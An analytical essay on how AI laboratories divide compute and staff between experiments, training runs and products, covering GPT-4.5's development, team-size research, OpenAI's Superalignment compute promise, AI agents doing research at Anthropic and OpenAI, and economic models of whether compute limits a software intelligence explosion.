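Patel asked Douglas whether a larger fraction of compute should go to experiments if a shortage of it was holding back research on Gemini. Douglas warned in reply that research confined to small scale can drift away from what works in large models.

Such drift happens partly because a change that wins a small test usually becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a team adopts ten changes, each with a measured gain of 1.1, but three of them are harmful at full scale, with a gain of only 0.9. If the gains multiply, the team expects a combined gain of 2.6 and gets 1.4. Without the three harmful changes, it would get 1.9. The team may also have chosen some later changes because they worked well with the harmful ones, so removing those three won't always fix the problem.

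Large runs also raise new research questions. Douglas said that good research often works backwards from problems that people want to solve, and that a team runs into many of these problems only when it scales up. With hyper-connections, for example, the surge in the loss at 27 billion parameters gave DeepSeek's researchers a specific fault to repair.

This is a convincing case for doing some large runs, but it doesn't establish how many a laboratory should do. Douglas gave no figure for Gemini. Epoch AI's 10% doesn't provide one for OpenAI either, because part of the other 90% went to large trial runs and unreleased models. A laboratory could use half of its R&D compute for large runs but only a small share for final training.

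Douglas also valued speed at small scale, and said that by far the best researchers he had seen could try experiments very fast. They need chips to be available when they have an idea, so a laboratory that fills all its chips with one large run slows them down, even if it makes up the lost chip-hours later.

### Ten times the compute

Patel described Douglas's guess, a fivefold speedup from ten times the compute, as an elasticity of 0.5. Elasticity here means the percentage by which research speeds up when compute increases by 1%. If it stays the same over the whole range, then

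$$\text{speedup} = (\text{increase in compute})^{e}$$

where e is the elasticity. For Douglas's guess, e is log 5 / log 10, which is about 0.7. Patel may have simply divided five by ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only 3.2 times faster.

At 0.7, a laboratory needs 2.7 times its current compute to double its speed, and at 0.5 it needs 4 times its current compute. Returns diminish at both values, but fairly slowly at 0.7.

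If Douglas's guess is right, OpenAI's final runs in 2024 slowed its other research only slightly. Moving their $480 million to other R&D would have raised that spending by about 11% and made research about 7% faster, but left OpenAI with no new models to sell. Moving the $1.8 billion it spent on inference to R&D would have made research about 24% faster, but OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT. These estimates assume that every dollar of R&D is equally useful and that a guess about a tenfold change also holds for small ones.

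It was also a very rough, off-the-cuff guess, and Douglas didn't define "faster". He was describing what would happen if his own program suddenly got more chips. The first doubling might help a lot because good experiments are already waiting, while the third might go mostly to experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. The benefit could therefore decline along the way and still average 0.7 over the tenfold increase.

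Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the share going to research stayed constant, an elasticity of 0.7 would make research about seven times faster. That speedup is hard to check because nobody outside the company has a good measure of its research speed.

The gain may also be smaller because larger final models need larger experiments to guide them. If a laboratory has ten times the compute but plans a final run ten times as large, it can run about as many trials at a tenth of full scale as before. Douglas seems to assume that the chips multiply while the models stay the same size. His guess also doesn't cover whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

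### Who decides

A laboratory has to split its chips first between customers and research, then between large runs and smaller experiments, and finally among teams and individual projects.

In a 2025 interview, Brockman called allocating compute at OpenAI "pain and suffering", because people keep bringing good proposals and there aren't enough chips for all of them. He said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share. So the people who judge which ideas are promising don't control how much compute research gets.

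Less is known about Anthropic. It told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but didn't disclose how it decides the split. It also said that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had available, so every chip that runs an experiment could have earned money from a customer instead. An experiment then costs the company the revenue it gives up, which may be well above the rental price used in the budget example.

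Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That figure counts all compute, including research, so revenue per dollar spent on serving customers was much higher. An executive looking only at that quarter's accounts would move chips from research to customers, but Anthropic devoted at least two thirds of its compute spending to R&D and internal use, presumably because it expects future revenue to depend on better models.

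### The 20% promised to Superalignment

The best-known dispute over compute inside a laboratory concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The company announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

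Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Altman described the commitment differently in August 2024, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and that it had said so in July 2023. On this reading, safety work by any team would count towards the 20%. But the 2023 announcement had introduced the 20% together with the new team, so Leike's staff had good reason to expect much of it.

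The two versions also measure the 20% against different totals. "Secured to date" refers to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including capacity it had ordered but not yet received. If that total was close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023, 20% would be roughly 21,000 H100-equivalents. That would have been a very large allocation for one research team in 2023, but only about 1% of the 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Altman's version has no cutoff date, so the amount of compute for safety would grow as OpenAI's total grew.

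The four-year period also leaves room for disagreement, because OpenAI could have planned to give the team little compute at first and more later. It dissolved the team after less than a year. But such a plan wouldn't explain why OpenAI turned down requests from a team that was short of chips, if Fortune's sources were right. To settle the matter, outsiders would need records of how much compute the team requested and received, and a statement from OpenAI of which total the 20% referred to.

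## Team size and speed: GPT-4.5, Gemini and Meta's reorganization

A laboratory that can't get more chips quickly can still put more people on a project. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, which took up most of the company's effort. Meta instead cut its AI unit in 2025, expecting a smaller one to make decisions faster. Both choices can make sense, because a large team speeds up some parts of the work and slows down others.

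### Hundreds of people for one model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest and best model for chat (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). Later that year, Sam Altman recorded a conversation with three of the people who built it: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pre-training; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency.

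The project began about two years before that conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster of chips was coming, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary with quotations. OpenAI aimed to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Smartness has no unit, but *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same conversation, records OpenAI's convention that each whole version number means a hundredfold step, so half a number means a tenfold step (10 × 10 = 100). Altman said the work took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

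The GPT-4.5 team began preparing a year before the training run. According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), the team started with GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new features one at a time, checking whether each kept its benefit as the models grew. Some of these test runs were very large, including one six to nine months before the launch that tested whether the model's design and the computing systems worked efficiently together. Even so, some features scaled differently in the final run than the earlier tests had suggested.

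No single cluster had enough chips for the run, so OpenAI trained the model across several at once. Engineers also had to change how the software managed the model's state, meaning the parameters and other numbers needed to resume the run after a stop.

More chips also mean more failures. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average and each failure stops the whole run for ten minutes (both numbers are invented). With 10,000 chips, a failure comes about every 4.4 hours and the run loses about 4% of its time. With 100,000 chips, a failure comes about every 26 minutes and the run loses about 38%. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Hardware also fails most often when it is new, so a team on a new cluster starts with the highest failure rates.

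OpenAI launched the run with many problems unsolved because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. One bug crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps, which is rare enough to ignore. Engineers saw several symptoms that seemed unrelated and voted on the most likely cause. They suspected their own low-level code, which handled most of the operations. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was a faulty summation function in PyTorch, the public software library that OpenAI used for a few corner cases. The function read the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data and in code that few other users ever run. An engineer found the bug by reading the code, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

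At first, training was also much slower than planned. At one point the team's status display showed about two years remaining. Engineers kept improving the system during the run, which shortened it and brought the estimate down to something practical.

### Why a repeat takes so few people

Paino estimated that five to ten people could probably retrain GPT-4 by 2025, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. His evidence was GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability that OpenAI trained with many of the methods from the GPT-4.5 program. He said that run took far fewer people, though he gave no number. (The magazine also applies Altman's "hundreds of people" to GPT-4, but the quotation in Deciphr AI's summary names GPT-4.5.)

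A first attempt takes more people mainly because nobody knows which problems it will have. Finding the PyTorch fault, for example, took a group of engineers with competing theories, but anyone who knows about it can avoid it by changing a line of code. Engineers repeating the work also already have monitoring software that can distinguish a broken chip from a bug in the model, and they use hardware whose early faults have already been dealt with.

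The second team also knows what a healthy run looks like. During GPT-4.5's training, about half the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless, but engineers had to investigate each one because they had no earlier curve from that kind of model to compare it with. Like a second team, Porian and colleagues had an advantage when they corrected OpenAI's scaling law, because they already knew the right answer.

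GPT-4 was also no longer near the limit of what OpenAI could run. A model that once needed the largest cluster might now fit easily on part of a newer one. Many of the coordination problems disappear when a training run no longer has to span several clusters.

Paino's figure is an estimate of how many people OpenAI would need in addition to the resources it already had. His small team would use training data that others had collected, software that hundreds of people had written, and a cluster that other staff kept running, so the estimate doesn't imply that a start-up with ten employees could have done the same.

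GPT-4.5 also shows that a huge effort can produce a model with a limited market. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that GPT-4.5 was 15 to 30 times as expensive to use as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. But some of the GPT-4.5 team's work had already gone into GPT-4o, which made it possible for a smaller team to build that model.

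### How a large team slows its experiments

Retraining GPT-4 means following a known method, but finding a better one takes many rounds of trying something, looking at the result and changing the next trial. Douglas told Patel that a person working alone can do this kind of research much faster. Code shared by many researchers gets complicated because it has to support all their experiments at once, while someone working alone can delete whatever gets in the way.

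Douglas's example was Alec Radford, who did much of the pioneering work at OpenAI. Douglas had heard that Radford mostly worked in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which a researcher can write and run small pieces of code, and that a colleague rewrote the results for large-scale use. If this secondhand account is right, Radford still needed a team. He could keep his experiments simple because someone else fitted them into the shared system.

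Code review adds to the delay. Changes to shared code can break other people's experiments, so a colleague usually has to check them first. If an experiment takes a day and each change waits another day for review, a researcher can complete only half as many rounds of experiments in a year. Douglas said that people respond by running several lines of work in parallel. That keeps them busy, but it doesn't help when one experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

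Queues for chips can take even longer. A simple model assumes a single set of chips, jobs that arrive at random, and job lengths that vary randomly. If the chips are busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait, measured in average job lengths, is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u}$$

At 50% use, a job waits as long as the average job takes. At 80% it waits four times as long, and at 95%, 19 times as long. A manager who sees idle chips as waste will want to push use towards 100%, but researchers need some chips to be idle if they want quick answers. This is one way a company can complete more experiments in total while each researcher learns more slowly.

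Merging changes also causes trouble. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of breaking something that everyone uses. With five changes a day, 90% of days pass without a breakdown. With fifty, only 36% do. Even changes that work separately may not work well together, as with the Transformer's components. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could interact, and thirty form 435. OpenAI added features to GPT-4's configuration one at a time, which made faults easier to trace but meant that each feature had to wait for the ones before it.

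### Counting the links between people

The number of pairs also matters for the team itself. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a team of n people has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible links between two people. He used this to help explain what became known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people who are already behind, somebody has to divide the work again, and the number of links rises.

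| Team size | Possible links | Links if divided into groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 50 | 1,225 | 235 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 3,475 |

In the last column, everyone talks to the others in their own group, and the group leaders talk to one another. A team of 500 then has 50 groups with 45 links each, plus 1,225 links between the leaders. That is less than 3% of the links in an undivided team of the same size.

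Without such a division, communication would take up all of a large team's time. If each link between two people took half a percent of each person's time, total output would peak at about 100 people, who would spend half their time talking. At 201 people, nobody would have time left for work. Real organizations avoid this because most people never need to talk to most of the others, so the formula gives only an upper limit on communication.

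But information that used to go directly between two people now passes through their leaders, which takes time and loses detail. Groups work best when their tasks are nearly independent, but the tasks in training a large model often depend on each other. For GPT-4.5, the machine-learning and systems teams had to design the model together, because choices such as the shapes of its matrices affect how fast the chips can run it.

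### Google's merger

Patel asked Douglas whether many capable assistants, possibly AI agents, would make a researcher like Radford much faster. Douglas asked in reply why, if helpers were enough, laboratories couldn't already speed up by hiring the hundreds or thousands of suitable people who exist.

Google had roughly 180,000 employees, many of them excellent software engineers. Douglas thought they ought to be a key advantage for Gemini, but he called using them "a very complex organizational problem". His team was shortest of chips and judgment, and more engineers wouldn't supply either.

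In April 2023, Google merged its internal research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had owned since 2014. Announcing the merger, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a single focused team with Google's computing resources would speed up progress. In 2024, he moved more of the company's model-building teams into the merged unit, Google DeepMind, partly to bring the most compute-intensive work together.

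The merger made the organization larger, but it could reduce duplicated work. Before 2023, DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla while other Google teams trained their own large models, such as LaMDA. Two laboratories that train competing models each need their own large training runs and engineers to look after them.

Pooling chips can also shorten queues. Suppose ten groups each have enough chips for one job at a time and keep them busy 90% of the time. In the queueing model, the average wait is nine times the average job length. If the groups pool their chips and still keep them 90% busy, the average wait falls to about two thirds of a job length, because a group can use chips that another would have left idle. This advantage depends on keeping chips available for small jobs, since a single large run that takes most of the pool would lengthen the queue for everyone else.

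Google launched the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. That timing is weak evidence of the merger's effect, because ChatGPT's success had already put Google under pressure to release a stronger model, and nobody can observe how fast two separate laboratories would have worked under the same pressure. Outsiders also have no measure of Google's research speed before the merger to compare with its later speed.

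### Meta's cuts

Meta gave almost the opposite reason for its reorganization. In the summer of 2025, it put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that July that frontier research works best with the smallest group that can hold the whole problem in their heads. He contrasted this with Meta's recommendation systems, where many people can run experiments in parallel.

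In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. Wang told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. This is close to Brooks's argument. The cuts affected older research groups as well as product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, the small group building Meta's next models.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, less than six months later. The release doesn't show whether the cuts helped, because the company had also changed its leadership, hired well-known researchers at very high pay, and increased its spending on chips. The cuts did not shrink the group responsible for the next models, which Wang had spared. They could have helped it indirectly, by removing people who had a say in its decisions or by freeing chips, or they could have deprived it of useful support.

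Pichai's stated aim was to stop two laboratories from duplicating each other's work, and Wang's was to involve fewer people in each decision. A company could pursue both aims. Neither executive published evidence on how much faster his researchers worked afterwards.

### Small and large teams in science

Researchers have measured the effect of team size more systematically in science, though they looked at the kind of work teams produce rather than how fast they work. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature* in 2019, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Most were scientific journal articles from the Web of Science database.

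They wanted to know whether a work replaces the ideas it builds on or develops them further. If later papers cite it and ignore its references, it has probably replaced them. If they cite it together with its references, it has probably extended them. The disruption index is

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the work. D ranges from −1 for pure development to +1 for pure disruption.

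Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one to fifty members, dropping by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and their work took longer to get attention.

Part of this effect could reflect differences between people or topics, since somebody who likes risky questions may also prefer to work alone. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, controlling for subject, and found that nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

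Two of their results make it harder to apply the finding to AI laboratories. Engineering and computing were among the few fields that didn't follow the pattern consistently. Researchers in these fields often publish at conferences, which the journal database leaves out, so this data can't settle whether the pattern holds for them. Small teams funded by large government agencies were also no more disruptive than large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or a plan fixed in advance, might explain this. A small team in a company may face similar limits if it needs a committee's approval to get chips.

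### The dispute over the measure

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result comes largely from how the index works. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list lowers D even if the work is just as original.

Suppose, for example, that 100 later papers cite a work but none of its references, 50 cite it with at least one of its references, and 850 cite only its references. D is then (100 − 50)/1,000, or 0.05. Now suppose the work were the same but listed twice as many references. Some of the 100 papers would also cite one of the added references, so the first two counts might become 80 and 70. Many more papers would cite only the references, perhaps 1,850. D would fall to (80 − 70)/2,000, or 0.005.

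To test this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. Across 47 million papers, the mean score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better than D at separating prize-winning papers and other recognized breakthroughs from ordinary ones.

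Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They say the new index rates almost all important work as disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported an unusual state of matter in sodium atoms, soon after another group had produced it in rubidium. The work won a share of a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier discovery. The paper scores −0.55 on D and +0.61 on the new index. Of the 107 Nobel papers in their sample with a negative D, 106 scored positive on the new index.

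The reason is that an obscure reference can hardly produce a negative score. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a work, and 100 of them also cite one of its references, which no other papers cite. The score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or +0.8, even though every paper that cites the reference also cites the work, which suggests development. Most reference lists contain many little-cited papers, and averaging gives each of them the same weight as a famous predecessor.

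This is a serious fault in the new index, but it doesn't show that the original result was right. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to write strongly developmental papers, those with the lowest 5% of scores. That test covers only the developmental end of the scale, so large teams could also write more of the most disruptive papers.

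Researchers also disagree about how the length of time over which they count citations affects the result. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had defended the original finding after accounting for reference length. They warned that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' work takes longer to have its effect. But Huang and Xie found that in older papers, D fell with team size even when they counted citations for only two years, until they equalized the reference lists.

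It seems fairly safe to say that large teams write many papers that extend existing work, but it remains open whether small teams are better at replacing it. Neither index measures how quickly a team reaches a result. Both sides study correlations, so a company can't infer from them that cutting a team from 500 people to 50 would make the remaining 50 more original.

### What large teams make possible

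Even a laboratory that is short of chips needs enough people to learn from the experiments it can run. Douglas said most outsiders would be surprised by how much work goes into interpreting results and finding out what went wrong. If one person can follow three experiments properly, five people can follow 15. If those five had enough chips for 60 experiments, they would leave most of the chips idle or collect results that nobody understands. A larger team can also split into groups that investigate different explanations for a problem at the same time, as OpenAI's engineers did with the PyTorch fault.

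Large teams can also employ specialists whose skills a small team would rarely need. According to Hamamoto, Tootoonchian said that at OpenAI's scale his team sees types of hardware failure that even the manufacturers haven't seen. A group of ten can't keep an expert on each type, so it would have to rent a working system from a larger organization or train a model small enough to avoid most of the failures.

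Tootoonchian thought that GPT-4.5 was already about as large as the old system could handle. For another tenfold increase, he wanted software that could cope with failures without people keeping the run going by hand, and a network that could work around its own faults without interrupting training. Building these takes more engineers in advance, but fewer might be needed to watch the run.

OpenAI has specialists working on the network. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, Mark Handley and Greg Steinbrecher describe a new design that lets very large numbers of chips work together. Steinbrecher said users no longer have to worry about jobs failing or how the system schedules them. If that holds in practice, a researcher at a large company could regain some of the speed that Douglas associated with working alone, because other people look after the machines.

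## AI agents as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI: which input runs short

Douglas doubted that more engineers would speed up Gemini much, because his team was short of chips and judgment. AI agents make it possible to test that view. An agent is a language model that can write and run programs, read the results and keep working on a task for hours. Suppose agents make research labor plentiful while chips stay scarce. Research should then speed up almost in proportion to the added labor if labor was the main constraint, and only a little if the main constraint was something else.

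### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

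The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

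Agents do best on tasks with a fixed goal and automatic scoring. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This comparison with people is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone, which depends on how slow the starting code was and so doesn't show how much faster a real training run could get.

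In a more open-ended trial, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23% after a week. The agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

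Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But for 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models are improving, but doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

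All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and some rely on Claude's own judgments. Even if they are accurate, they measure code, tasks and impressions, and a laboratory can produce far more of all three without finding better training methods any faster. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and employees come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

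OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But AI labor is still subject to the compute shortage, because agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

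### Labor and compute in one formula

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies one to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

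Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labor, and today's level of each is 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. It differs from the elasticity Patel and Douglas discussed, which is how much research speeds up when only compute increases.

If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute so well that enough of it makes research arbitrarily fast. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), which also has no ceiling. Below 1, extra labor helps less and less, and Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) while compute is fixed.

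Suppose a laboratory gets 900 times as much labor and no more chips. At an elasticity of 1, research becomes √900 = 30 times faster. For an elasticity of about 0.71, ρ is −0.4. Then 900^(−0.4) is 0.066, its average with 1 is 0.533, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives 4.8. The same calculation for other values gives the following:

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Speed with 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
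|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | none |

The top row matches a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If half of a project's time goes to human work and half to waiting for runs to finish, making the human work instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. A higher elasticity means the extra labor also shortens the waiting.

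For small increases in labor, the elasticity makes little difference. If every researcher did the work of four, as Anthropic's survey suggests, research would be 1.8 times faster at an elasticity of 0.71 and twice as fast at an elasticity of 1. Outsiders can't detect a difference that small, so they can't yet tell from the experience of 2026 which elasticity is closer to the truth.

The equal weights are also an assumption. Douglas's guess about ten times the compute implies a weight of roughly 0.7 for compute. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, 900 times the labor would make research only 7.7 times faster.

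Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson. Epoch AI has cited an elasticity of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. In a software-only feedback loop, often called a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would keep speeding up the improvement of AI software without additional chips. Epoch AI argued that at an elasticity like 0.7, this loop would die out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. But an AI laboratory is very different from a factory, so it would be better to estimate the elasticity from laboratories themselves.

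### Two opposite estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. A company that minimizes its costs buys more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper, and the size of its response reveals the elasticity:

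$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to compute prices, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 will use six times as much compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of zero will use the same amount per employee as before.

The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over the decade, and laboratories used far more compute per employee. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58. If that is right, a fixed supply of compute does not put a hard limit on research speed, and 900 times the labor would make research about 300 times faster, assuming labor and compute are weighted equally.

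But laboratories were also training much larger final models by the end of the decade, and larger models may need larger experiments to guide them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the final run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. By this measure near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because the computation each one needed grew faster than the price of computation fell. Their cost also rose faster than wages, yet laboratories devoted a growing share of their spending to them, as buyers do when they can't easily replace something that is getting more expensive. The second estimate of the elasticity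 is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra labor is useless unless experiments increase too.

The data is too weak to choose between these estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on OpenAI's reported spending in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error wouldn't affect the estimates, because the method depends on changes. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes unless x does, even though it is supposed to be one of the inputs that vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their headcounts also include product and operations staff, and they had to piece together many of the wages from job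 postings and salary websites.

The high estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1, though its margin of error includes values above 1. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

To work out what the elasticity means for a feedback loop, Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI able to replace human researchers already exists. The quality of algorithms, A, then improves at a rate proportional to

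$$A^{\phi}\,F^{\lambda}$$

F is research effort, which combines compute and labor as in the production function. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. The exponent φ measures whether earlier discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which increases F.

If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is above 1, which earlier researchers consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is above 1. In that case, even a human team of constant size would have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

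### The case that experiments are indispensable

People who have worked in leading laboratories tend to expect compute to hold agents back. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five of them in March 2024 to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is the 900-fold increase in labor used above. The copies had their own chips, and compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated how long a given amount of progress would take:

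| Researcher | Progress without agents, and time needed with them | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

Every answer is far below 900, and most are well below 30. One researcher said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labor would mostly lengthen the queue. Another listed many things to improve, from data selection to optimizers, but said testing each would still take compute.

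Some also doubted that small tests could replace large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. If small models can't learn from this method, even careful analysis at that size would not reveal its benefit, which makes this a more serious obstacle than noise.

The interviews are a small sample drawn from the interviewers' own professional networks, and the answers are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced. They also date from before agents could do much research. They are mainly useful for showing where informed people disagree. Researcher 1 estimated that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while Researcher 3 estimated tenfold. Estimates of the speedup from eliminating all bugs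 ranged from 5% to fivefold.

### How more thought could stretch the same chips

Davidson accepts that AI research needs experiments but thinks the economists' estimates exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, but agents could raise it by several orders of magnitude. Economists have never tested the formula over such a range.

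Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Brilliant factory workers still need their machines, but a brilliant researcher might find an experiment that makes ten others unnecessary. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Like the interviews, the survey records opinion, but it shows why the number of workers may be the wrong measure of labor.

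The bottleneck might also ease over time. In most industries, when many workers arrive, equipment runs short at first, and companies later reorganize to make better use of the workers. Long-run data fits an elasticity close to 1. Reorganizing takes people years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking agents might do it in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the agents have to test the new way of working in training runs, which take as long as before.

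He also argues that laboratories run short of experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. On this view, software progress itself relieves the shortage of experiments.

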